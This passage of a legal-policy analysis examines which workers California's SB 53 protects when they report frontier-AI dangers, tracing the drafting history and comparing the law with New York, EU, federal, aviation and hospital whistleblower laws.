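The definition does not make clear whether a contractor needed a risk role to be protected. The phrase beginning "involved with" follows "unpaid advisors" without a comma. Courts sometimes apply such a phrase only to the last item before it, in which case only advisors would have needed a risk role and every contractor, even a caterer, would have been protected. A court could also have applied it to the whole list. That reading seems more likely, because it is hard to see why the Legislature would have required a risk role of a virologist on an advisory panel but not of a caterer. It would have protected a contractor who tested models for weapons knowledge, but not one who redesigned the company's website.

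The second difficulty is whether "contractor" included an individual. SB 1047 took its definition from section 1777.1 of the Labor Code, which bars contractors who break the law from public works projects. The February draft of SB 53 seems to reproduce that wording, which covers "a firm, corporation, partnership, or association and its responsible managing officer", along with any supervisors, managers and officers whom the Labor Commissioner finds responsible for a willful violation. The list suits a rule about penalties, but it is a strange way to define who is protected. A freelance tester who had set up her own company could have said that she was its responsible officer. One who worked under her own name would have had to argue that she was a one-person firm. An unpaid adviser who looked at the same test results would not have needed either argument.

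SB 1047 was much clearer about the staff of contractor firms. Its ban on silencing or punishing employees applied to "a contractor or subcontractor of the developer" as well as to the developer, so an evaluation firm could not have fired an employee for warning the attorney general about a client's model. Defining a contractor as a firm worked well here because it identified a business that had to obey the rule. The bill also required developers to open their anonymous internal channel to contractors' employees who worked on covered models, with the same protection against retaliation as the developer's own staff. SB 53 has no equivalent of either rule.

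### The February 2025 draft

When Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, it contained only a statement of intent to legislate on frontier AI. The amended bill of February 27 added the whistleblower chapter. The chapter defined "employee" to include people who worked for wages or a salary, and the same contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers that SB 1047 had covered.

The drafters evidently copied the clause from SB 1047. The clause referred to "the risk of critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives", terms that SB 1047 had defined but the new draft had not. The draft's own terms were "critical risk" and "foundation model". The California Legislature left the clause unchanged in the March 27 version.

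In both bills, the phrase came after the word "including" and extended a group that already contained every employee. An engineer with no safety duties therefore did not have to satisfy it, but a contractor or adviser probably did.

The February draft was still weaker than SB 1047 for outsiders, because it applied only to the developer. It would not have protected an evaluation firm's employee from retaliation by the firm, as SB 1047 would have. She could have argued that it barred the developer from retaliating against her, since it defined an employee as someone who works for "an employer", without specifying which one.

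Dropping the duty on contractors also meant that the definition of "contractor" served only to identify protected workers, which it did badly. Read literally, the draft would have protected a supervisor at a contractor firm only after the Labor Commissioner had found her personally responsible for a willful violation of the whistleblower chapter. Nobody can have intended that, and a court would have looked for another meaning, but an individual freelancer could not have counted on that.

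In one respect, the enacted law may treat a misclassified freelancer better than the February draft would have. The draft had its own definition of an employee, based on a contract of employment, and a developer could have argued that this definition displaced the ABC test. The enacted chapter has no definition of its own to support that argument.

### The July version

By July 8, the bill had separate rules for employees and outside organizations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. The rule for employees protected "an employee" regardless of her duties.

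The other rule covered any organization that supplied a developer with goods or services "related to the assessment, management, or addressing of catastrophic risk", and that organization's employees. A developer could not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the bill to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself. The bill still used assessing, managing and addressing risk to define which outsiders were covered.

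This rule suited evaluators better than the February clause because it named evaluation firms and their staff directly instead of relying on a definition from public works law. It also protected the firm itself, while neither SB 1047 nor the enacted law clearly protects a firm that wants to warn the state. But the committee's description of this rule, unlike its description of the rule for employees, does not include a ban on retaliation. A developer could not have enforced a confidentiality agreement to block an evaluator's warning, but it could apparently have cancelled the firm's contract in response.

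It is less clear whether the bill protected individuals who were neither employees nor part of an organization. The committee's synopsis referred to protection for "employees and contractors of large developers", which suggests that freelancers had some protection. The committee's list of the bill's defined terms did not include "employee", and its account of the whistleblower rules did not mention unpaid advisers. The amendments it summarized for the July hearing, such as an audit requirement and a revenue threshold, did not change who was protected.

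### The September amendments

The September 5 version replaced "an employee" with "a covered employee". The three verbs now determined which employees qualified, and the wording around them also changed.

| | Whom the phrase limited | Link to the risk | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and the February draft | Unpaid advisers, and probably contractors | "involved with" | "critical harm" |
| July 8 version | Outside organizations and their staff | "related to" | "catastrophic risk" |
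| September 5 version and enacted law | Employees | "responsible for" | "critical safety incidents" |

The new link is stricter, so SB 1047 asked less of an unpaid adviser than SB 53 asks of an employee.

The change in the risk partly widens protection, because critical harm meant a disaster and a critical safety incident need not be one. That helps some employees, such as the engineer in charge of warehouse robots, qualify under the enacted law. It does not make up for the main change, since SB 1047 would have protected all of them without any test.

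The requirement that developers notify their staff changed in a similar way. SB 1047 required notice to employees working on covered models, a smaller group than the one it protected. The February draft required notice to all employees, and the enacted law requires it only for covered employees.

Two sets of amendments to SB 53, dated September 2 and September 5, came between the July hearing and the final wording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed all the changes since July together in its analysis for the September 11 hearing, so the analysis does not show which set introduced the limit on employees. The committee wrote that recent amendments had removed contractors "from the definition of 'covered employees'". If that is exact, an intermediate version applied a "covered employee" test that still included contractors, and the Legislature removed them in a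 second step. The committee may equally have been using the new term for the old definition.

The analysis gave the removal of contractors much more prominence than the limit on employees. Its opening synopsis listed "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the ways the bill had been narrowed to meet opponents' concerns. The list did not mention the limit on employees, unless the entry about "narrowing and refining various definitions" was meant to include it. The synopsis also described the bill as protecting "employees of frontier model developers". Only the description of the bill's provisions, several pages later, showed that most of those employees had lost the bill's protection for danger reports.

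This also affects how much weight to give the list of supporters at the end of the analysis. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print late the week before. An organization on the list may have endorsed a bill that protected every employee, so its listing is poor evidence that it accepted the narrower definition.

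### What the governor's working group advised

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. SB 53's supporters presented the bill as carrying out the group's recommendations, so it matters whether the group recommended limiting whistleblower protections to certain jobs.

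The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted advice from the report about what whistleblowers may report. The working group observed that existing protections tend to apply when a whistleblower raises an appropriate topic and follows established reporting procedures. It noted that many of those protections focus on violations of law, but that a company could take a clear risk without breaking the law, for example by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. It concluded that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of" activities, perhaps drawing on good-faith reporting in fields such as cybersecurity.

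That passage supports protection for danger reports, which SB 53 provides. It names no category of worker to include or exclude, and "may consider" is mild advice even about danger reports.

The committee quoted the same passage in July, when the bill protected any employee, and in September, when it protected only covered employees. Both times it added that the bill "takes these recommendations into account". That was fair as far as topics were concerned. But the statement cannot be evidence that the working group favoured protecting only the narrower group, because the committee had said the same of the broader version in July.

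The working group also supported the use of outside testers, calling third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base" and citing its scale, diversity and independence from developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage in July to support independent audits. The quoted passage does not discuss retaliation against outside testers, although its argument for using them is also a reason to protect those who find a danger. In its September discussion of whistleblowers, the committee did not attribute the removal of contractors or the limit on employees to the working group's advice.

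## How other whistleblower laws decide who is protected

SB 53 resembled other whistleblower laws more closely in July 2025, when it protected every employee, than when Newsom signed it. The table compares SB 53 with New York's general whistleblower law, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, a bill before Congress on AI whistleblowers, the US aviation statute and California's own law for hospital staff. Unlike the signed version of SB 53, none of the five makes protection depend on an employee's duties.

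| Law | Employees | Individual contractors | Former staff | Danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Only those with a risk role | Only if legally employees | Unclear | Yes, if catastrophic |
| New York, section 740 | All | Yes, if they employ nobody | Yes | Yes |
| EU Directive | All | Yes | Yes | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules |
| Federal AI bill (not enacted) | All | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there was no appropriate response |
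| US aviation statute | All | Not expressly | Yes, under Labor Department rules | No |
| California hospital law | All | Yes, for doctors and other health care workers | Not stated | Yes, if it concerns patient care |

### New York's general law

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, in the text on CounselStack's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers anyone who works for pay under an employer's direction. It also covers former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors, unless they are employers themselves. Dorsey's *New Whistleblower Protections for NY Employees* (2022), a law firm's note, observed that covering these last two groups sets New York apart from many other states. The wider definition took effect on January 26, 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law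 Section 740*.

Section 740 protects employees who report dangers as well as those who report violations. An employee reporting a danger must reasonably believe that her employer's practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of casualties and does not list the ways in which the harm must come about. LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. That reading may be too broad, because the danger must be to the public, but the threshold is still far below SB 53's.

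The section applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". The legislature added these words in 2021, as the marked-up bill in Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) shows. They address earlier rulings by some US courts that an employee whose job was to report problems had no claim, because she was only doing her job when she reported one. Safety staff risked losing protection under those rulings, whereas under SB 53 only safety staff are protected when they report dangers.

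Two pretraining engineers at the same developer, one in San Francisco and one in New York, might both conclude that a new model could help someone make a pathogen. If the company has broken no law and both engineers warn a state official, the company can fire the San Francisco engineer without violating California's section 1107.1 or section 1102.5, while New York's section 740 protects the New York engineer.

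Before going to a public body, the New York engineer must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. SB 53 does not require this of anyone. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The second exception would often apply to test results that managers have already seen.

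New York's section 740 is weaker than California's law in other ways. It does not require an employer to justify a dismissal by clear and convincing evidence, as California's law does, so a safety researcher who qualifies as a covered employee may have an easier case in California. It also covers only practices "of the employer", so it probably does not stop an evaluation firm from dismissing an employee who reports a danger at the developer whose model she tested.

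### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no whistleblower section, either in the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) or in the replacement text she approved on March 27, 2026 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

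An earlier version of the New York bill, which the State Senate printed in June 2025, did include whistleblower protections. It covered every employee and corporate officer of a large developer who reported to the developer or the attorney general an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" that risk. As in SB 1047, that condition applied only to contractors and advisers, but the New York definition of a contractor expressly included sole proprietors.

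The bill history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates that print to June 3 and the next, which omits the section, to June 9. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the March 2026 amendment, but the bill texts contradict this, as does MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which places the removal in an earlier amendment.

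The legislature may have thought that section 740 made the RAISE Act's own protection unnecessary, but neither text gives a reason. Both texts preserve rights under existing law, so section 740 continues to apply. Most staff lost little because section 740 already covered every employee, with a lower threshold for danger and a longer list of permitted recipients of reports. From January, it will also protect anyone who reports a breach of the RAISE Act, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

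Outsiders lost more protection through the removal. The June 3 version of the bill applied to a developer's contractors as well as the developer, so an evaluation firm could not have dismissed an employee for reporting a client's dangerous model. It also named unpaid advisers, whom section 740 does not mention.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

Directive 2019/1937 requires each EU member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. Under Article 4, states must protect workers, self-employed people, shareholders, board members (including non-executive ones), volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. They must also protect job applicants and people whose job has ended.

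This list includes all five outsiders considered earlier, among them the full-time freelancer, the unpaid virologist and the outside director. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, as LawAI noted of family members. It extends the same protection to legal entities connected with the person who reports, so a developer would be retaliating against an evaluation firm if it cancelled the firm's contract because one of the firm's staff had reported the developer. California law does not give the firm comparable protection.

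The Directive comes closest to excluding people by job in its treatment of lawyers and doctors, because it leaves national rules on professional privilege in place. An in-house lawyer is therefore in a difficult position in Europe too, but because of what she may reveal rather than whether she works on safety.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of that act. The Directive protects reports of breaches, defined as acts that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of the rules, so its wording is closer to Section 1102.5 than to SB 53's protection for danger reports. But failing to address a danger can itself breach the AI Act, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include large-scale threats to public health and safety. An engineer in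 Paris who thinks her company is releasing a model with an unmitigated risk of helping someone make a pathogen can therefore report a suspected breach. The same facts may not be a violation in San Francisco, because SB 53 does not impose this duty and requires a developer to follow only the framework it wrote for itself.

A broad duty on companies can therefore provide some of the protection of a broad whistleblower law, but not all of it, since an engineer may fear a danger that the company has assessed and mitigated as well as anyone could. The Directive also works through national legislation, so a researcher employed in California has little hope of relying on it against her employer.

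### The federal AI whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect any current or former employee or independent contractor, without requiring them to show a safety role. Its term for these people, "covered individual", is therefore broader than SB 53's "covered employee".

The bill would protect workers who report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to recipients such as regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and supervisors. A worker who won her case would get her job back and double her lost pay, and no contract could waive her rights.

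In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to its phrase about an appropriate response. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They also note that the bill omits violations of state law. An engineer who reported that her company had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections unless the same facts broke a federal law or amounted to a danger the company had failed to address appropriately.

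The analysis's other main criticism is that the bill does not cover outside evaluators in relation to the developer, because their contracts are with their own firms. The analysis proposes protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Even without that change, the bill appears to improve on California law in one respect, because it binds any employer that pays a covered individual, even if that employer did not cause the danger she reports. For example, an evaluation firm could not punish its employee for warning Congress that a client had ignored a danger.

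The bill has not advanced in Congress. Its latest action, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, was referral to the Senate's health, education and labor committee on May 15, 2025. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, were still urging Congress in August to strengthen the proposals. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it in the next four weeks.

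A separate House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would preempt state AI laws and set rules for how employers treat workers who raise AI concerns, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026). If Congress preempted SB 53's whistleblower sections, the federal definition of a protected worker would matter more than California's.

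### Aviation and hospitals

Congress passed the aviation whistleblower statute, section 42121 of title 49 of the US Code, in 2000. It originally applied to airlines and their contractors, and in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The statute protects "an employee" regardless of job duties, so an airline accountant who finds falsified maintenance records has the same claim as a mechanic.

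The statute does contain a test based on function, but it applies to companies. It defines a contractor as a company that performs "safety-sensitive functions", so employees of an engine-repair firm qualify, but employees of a firm that prints boarding passes may not. SB 53's July draft used a similar test for outside organizations.

Aviation law protects reports of safety-rule violations, but not reports of dangers that break no rule. Its closest California counterpart is therefore Section 1102.5, which also covers every employee. SB 53's role limit affects reports of danger, so the aviation statute does not show that the limit is abnormal.

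California's hospital law is a fairer comparison. Section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code bars a health facility from retaliating against a patient, employee, member of the medical staff or other health care worker for a complaint about the quality of care or conditions there. The complaint need not allege a violation of law, and it can go to the facility, an accrediting body or any government entity. If the facility punishes the person within 120 days of the complaint, a court presumes retaliation unless the facility rebuts the presumption.

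In 2007, the Legislature extended California's health facility whistleblower law to medical staff and other health care workers. Many doctors in California hospitals are not employees, because state law generally prevents hospitals from employing them, so a law limited to employees would have missed some of the people best able to recognize unsafe treatment. Outside evaluators are in a similar position at AI companies, but the Legislature did not extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to them when it passed the law in 2025.

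### Whether broad coverage is workable

The comparison suggests that SB 53's limit on which employees it protects is unusual, particularly since SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act, the two bills most like it, had no such limit. But the comparison covers only five laws, and some other statute may well limit protection for danger reports to certain jobs.

Legislatures that chose broad coverage have tended to widen it later. New York added contractors and former staff, Congress added aircraft manufacturers, and California added hospital doctors. Coverage also widened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal fraud law for public companies. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many of them because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress added subsidiaries to the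 law in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

That history is a reason to worry about SB 53's wording. When a statute is unclear about whom it protects, employers will contest that point first, and a worker can lose before anyone considers what she reported. The history is weaker evidence that broad laws cost little to administer, because legislators may extend a law for political reasons without measuring its costs.

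### Evidence on unfounded reports

There seem to be no good figures on how often reports under section 740 or California's hospital law turn out to be unfounded. Many of these reports go to a supervisor and never reach a public body that could count them. The Sarbanes-Oxley dismissals do not show how often reports of fraud are unfounded either, because they concern claims of retaliation. A worker whose case failed because the law did not cover her employer may have been right about the fraud.

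Aviation offers a better way to judge the quality of whistleblower reports, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates the safety allegation while the Labor Department investigates the retaliation claim. The share of allegations that the FAA confirms would be some evidence of that quality, though even an unconfirmed report may have been reasonable when the employee made it.

The broad laws address groundless claims with fees or penalties rather than by limiting protection to certain jobs. A New York court may order an employee to pay her employer's legal fees if her suit had no basis in law or fact. Under the aviation statute, whose procedure the federal AI bill would adopt, the Labor Department can award an employer up to $1,000 in fees for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint. The EU Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. These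 rules punish bad faith but do little about engineers who are sincerely mistaken.

### Differences in what people report and to whom

Even a reliable figure from another industry would be hard to apply to AI. An aviation employee can compare what she saw with a detailed safety rule, and a nurse can describe a particular patient's treatment. A danger report under SB 53 is a prediction that a model could contribute to a kind of disaster that has not yet happened. Such predictions may be wrong more often, whoever makes them. LawAI suggested that the role limit could produce better-informed reports, because the people responsible for these risks are well placed to judge them. That is plausible, but the other laws provide no evidence for it because none has a comparable limit.

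Hospital and aviation complaints can go to agencies with inspectors who know the field. LawAI found that California's attorney general, who receives reports under SB 53, needs access to specialist expertise and has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. A modest number of mistaken reports could burden that office more than a larger number would burden an aviation regulator. But SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for danger than New York's section 740 does, so extending it to all employees would not necessarily bring in as many reports as the New York law allows.

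## The case against the limit and the reasons given for it

Most criticism of SB 53's role limit concerns workers like the pretraining engineer. If their company has broken no law, it can fire them for warning the state about a dangerous model. Two groups that supported early drafts told the San Francisco Public Press that they regretted the final wording. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents technology whistleblowers, wrote that the broadest definition of a whistleblower is always the most protective. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, objected that the protections now reach "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

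Some critics overstate the loss. The Public Press wrote that companies could legally discipline, sue or fire insiders whose jobs SB 53 does not cover. That is true for danger reports, but Section 1102.5 still protects those employees if they tell the attorney general that the company lied about its safety tests. The outlet's comparison of whistleblower laws also lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, although a covered employee can warn of a catastrophe that has not happened. Rosenberg said that an employee must "demonstrably prove" how much damage a risk would cause, but the employee needs only reasonable cause. Luskin concluded that the law would be "all but unusable for whistleblowers", but violation reports have no casualty threshold.

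The complaint that survives these corrections concerns dangers that break no law, which are exactly what SB 53's sponsors had wanted employees to report.

### Who notices danger first

In April 2025, when the bill protected every employee, its three sponsors and their allies wrote to California's Senate Judiciary Committee. The sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They argued that "AI researchers and engineers will likely be the first to know" if a product seriously threatens public safety. They added that the general law usually protects people who report hazards in older industries, because those hazards tend to break an existing rule, while dangerous conduct at an AI company might be legal.

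The committee made a similar case in its own analysis. It reasoned that government agencies mostly lack the expertise to judge these models without inside information, so the state depends on employees with technical knowledge. That argument applies whatever an employee's job duties, to an engineer who watches a training run as much as to a researcher who tests the finished model. The committee had received no timely letters of opposition at that stage.

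The best reply is LawAI's suggestion that the limit produces better-informed reports, though LawAI listed the limit mainly as a weakness. The suggestion has some merit, because a researcher who tests models for biological weapons risks knows what a novice could already do without the model, while a training engineer who sees an alarming result may not know this.

But SB 53 already screens out poorly informed reports by requiring reasonable cause. Dropping the role limit would extend protection to engineers who meet that standard, so the limit mostly excludes reports that are good enough to qualify. The limit might still spare the attorney general some weak reports, because an engineer who knows she is unprotected will probably not send one, but it would also deter her from sending a strong one.

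The limit also makes protection depend on how many safety staff a company chooses to employ. According to press accounts that AIWI collected, xAI's safety organization had two or three people for most of 2025, and OpenAI disbanded two dedicated safety teams in under two years. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm this. If a court read "covered employee" narrowly, to mean only the safety team, a company with three safety researchers might have only three people who could safely report a danger. Cutting the team would leave fewer protected reporters when outsiders had most reason to want them. The broad reading reduces this problem because security engineers and others would still qualify.

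Another reason to want reports from people who do not manage the risk is that a manager who approved a weak safeguard would be reporting her own mistake. Some people do that, but only between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker (2026), *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, had any part in the wrongdoing they reported.

That study is the closest thing to data on who raises the alarm. Beri and Baker took a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization responsible, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Almost all understood the general scope of the wrongdoing before they reported it.

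These figures support protecting insiders, and not only senior ones, but they do not settle the argument about roles. The researchers grouped the insiders by seniority, so the figures do not show how many were responsible for managing the problem they reported. The sample is small, contains only famous cases in which someone came forward, and ends before the current AI companies became important.

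Both safety staff and other workers at AI companies notice problems, so a law that protects only one group will leave some of the people who notice them unprotected. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarizes 16 safety-related disclosures that insiders made anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. The sources included engineers at Meta and more than 30 current and former xAI data labellers. In other cases, safety staff knew first. Former employees said that safety teams at X and xAI had repeatedly warned management that its tools could produce sexual images of children.

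### Whether unclear status keeps people quiet

Luskin argued that SB 53's qualifications would have a "further chilling effect" on employees with reasonable concerns and would make lawsuits long and expensive. An employee unsure whether the law covers her would report a danger at her own risk.

She may also not want to ask whether she is covered. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies, and many did not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. *Call on AI Companies* quotes one insider who found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking the legal department "am I a covered employee?" would be even more awkward, since few people have a reason to ask unless they are thinking about a report. Another insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal, and a clearer definition would do little to prevent those.

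Supporters of the limit do not seem to have answered this criticism directly. They could point to the notice of rights, though a posted notice does not tell an employee whether she is covered. They could also argue that unclear wording has some advantages for staff. If the Legislature had listed the protected jobs, it might well have included only the safety team, and the security engineer would have lost a good argument for being covered.

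Nobody has measured how many people the uncertainty deters from reporting. Over 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worried about retaliation, but all of them reported anyway. The attorney general's yearly summaries will cover only the reports received, so they won't show how many employees decided against reporting.

A survey by AIWI and Coventry University may help. They have invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions anonymously about what they could report, what stops them and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have done so yet. Because the respondents will be volunteers, the results will be better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each reason is.

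### Trade secrets

Sunny Gandhi of Encode has given the fullest public defence of the limit. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He said Encode had tried to balance public protection against the labs' wish to keep their trade secrets. Encode had itself told the Senate in April that engineers would probably know first.

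The worry has a basis in the text, because section 1107.1 lacks the general law's trade secret exception. Extending the section to every employee would let many more people give the state sensitive documents without risking their jobs.

However, protected reports go to officials or people inside the company, not to the public, and the California Legislature exempted reports that reach the attorney general from the public records law. The attorney general may share a report with other parts of the state government but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

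The reason is weakest for internal reports. If a pretraining engineer tells her manager that a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, no secret leaves the company, yet section 1107.1 does not protect her, because the role limit applies to every recipient on the list. Internal reports are common. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside their organization, and AIWI found that most of the named AI and technology whistleblowers it studied did too.

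The limit also poorly separates people who know secrets from those who do not. Safety researchers and the security staff who guard the weights have access to some of the most valuable information a developer owns. They are the employees most likely to be covered, but the limit excludes a recruiter who knows no technical secrets.

Some risk would remain if the law covered all employees. Each additional report creates another copy of sensitive material that hackers could steal from a state office. The phrase "federal authority" has no definition, so California's safeguards would not control everything that happens to a report once a federal agency has it. The Legislature could have dealt with this more directly by protecting all employees and requiring them to disclose no more confidential detail than the report needs. That rule would have restrained safety staff as well.

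### Unfair use of the protections

Gandhi also worried that if too many people had protection, many "might take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies". The Public Press reported no example from him. Shortly before the final vote, an opponent of the bill made a more specific version of this argument in *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, warning of a "layoff shield". The writer argued that an employee who expected to lose her job could claim retaliation, obtain a court order on weak evidence and freeze the company's decision for months. The order would stay in force during an appeal, which would push the company to settle.

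The writer, who disclaimed expertise in labor law, is right that SB 53 sets a low standard for temporary relief: a court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. But the violation is retaliation, so the judge needs some reason to think that the company acted because of a protected report. An employee would struggle to show this if the company had drawn up its layoff list before she reported anything. The company can also still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

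Restricting the protection to safety staff does little to stop employees from using reports to avoid layoffs. As LawAI noted, any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 can seek the same kind of order under the general law. A product manager who wanted to save her job unfairly could allege that the company had breached its own framework. The limit only stops her from alleging a catastrophic danger, which would be harder to support.

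Out of Control recommended requiring initial evidence that the report led to the dismissal, confining emergency orders to the employee's job and pay, speeding up appeals, and making people who file meritless claims bear some of the cost. The post did not propose limiting which employees the law covers. The recommended changes would also discourage bad claims from safety researchers, which the role limit cannot do.

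The post also objected that lawyers suing a company over something else could demand the quarterly reports its directors receive from the anonymous channel and use them to show that the board knew about a problem. This fits Gandhi's remark about companies being "dragged in public or in private". The role limit probably reduces the legal risk somewhat, because more reporters would mean more records. The post suggested protecting the records with legal privilege or sending them only to an ethics committee.

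The number of people who might report is uncertain. AIWI's response to the first draft, *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, estimated that only "hundreds or low thousands" of people would be in a position to make the reports the bill protected. AIWI gave no calculation, and the estimate is more than a year old. AIWI also acknowledged the concern that there could be hundreds of reports of small risks. SB 53 addresses that concern mainly through its threshold for catastrophic risk, which critics such as Rosenberg consider too high.

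### The business groups' objection

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to any special whistleblower rule for AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced their joint letter on the September 5 version of SB 53, which already contained the role limit. The groups wrote that the bill "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry", and that a one-off standard would set a poor precedent and cause confusion.

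The groups' stronger argument was that judgments of danger are subjective. An employer can look up what the law forbids, but a report of danger depends on someone's view of the risk, and competent people researching new technology may disagree about what is dangerous. The groups wanted a clear rule so that everyone would know when a developer's activities should be reported.

Their claim that current law already covers whistleblowing about AI safety is correct for reports of violations but wrong for reports of dangers that break no law, which is the gap the sponsors had described. California has also had a whistleblower rule for hospitals for years, so a rule for one industry is not new. Senator Wiener, in contrast, understated existing law when he told the Public Press that he knew of no earlier law protecting reports of safety practices that might be legal, since the hospital law protects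 such reports about patient care.

The subjectivity objection deserves more weight, and it suggests a better defence of the role limit than its supporters gave. If a report rests on judgment, a legislature might reasonably protect only people whose job is to exercise that judgment. But the limit depends only on whether an employee has safety duties, so a junior analyst with a month's experience may qualify while a senior engineer who designed the model does not.

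The business groups did not make this argument in the letter as the committee printed it. They objected to the subject matter of danger reports and did not ask the Legislature to let fewer people make them. Their passage on trade secrets was about the documents that developers must publish or send to the state, and their passage on whistleblowers did not mention trade secrets. Even with the role limit, they opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further.

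Anthropic supported the bill and praised its "clear whistleblower protections" in a letter that the committee also reproduced, but it did not comment on which employees should have them. LawAI and Luskin found these protections far from clear.

### What lawmakers said about the change

The Assembly committee introduced its list of late amendments with the phrase "to address opposition concerns", which explains their general direction but not why the bill protects only certain employees.

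The committee's hearing on September 11, 2025 did not supply a reason for the limit. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) is a transcript of the short session, in which each side had two main witnesses with two minutes each. Wiener went through the recent amendments, covering the computing threshold, the smaller companies, the penalty and the attorney general's lost power to write regulations. He mentioned whistleblowers only to say that their protections also applied to smaller models. He did not say that most employees had lost protection for reporting dangers.

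He then described the bill as protecting "someone who's working at a AI lab" who sees a danger to public safety and wants to speak without fear of retribution. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the protections would allow "individuals in these companies" to come forward, and that she believed they had been in the bill since the beginning. Both descriptions fit the July version much better than the one before the committee. A member who followed the discussion without reading the definitions could easily have thought the bill still covered every engineer. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1.

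Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. He said they responded to good-faith concerns and brought the bill closer to the recommendations of the governor's working group, but he did not connect the role limit to any particular participant. The limit seems unlikely to have been the working group's idea, since the Public Press reported that the group had favoured covering all employees, contractors and third parties.

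Just after the bill passed, the Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, and he said he could not recall details from the rush at the end of the session. When the outlet then asked his office which organizations and people had been involved, a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer. The outlet also requested legislative records, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The committee cited an exemption that permits but does not require it to withhold those communications.

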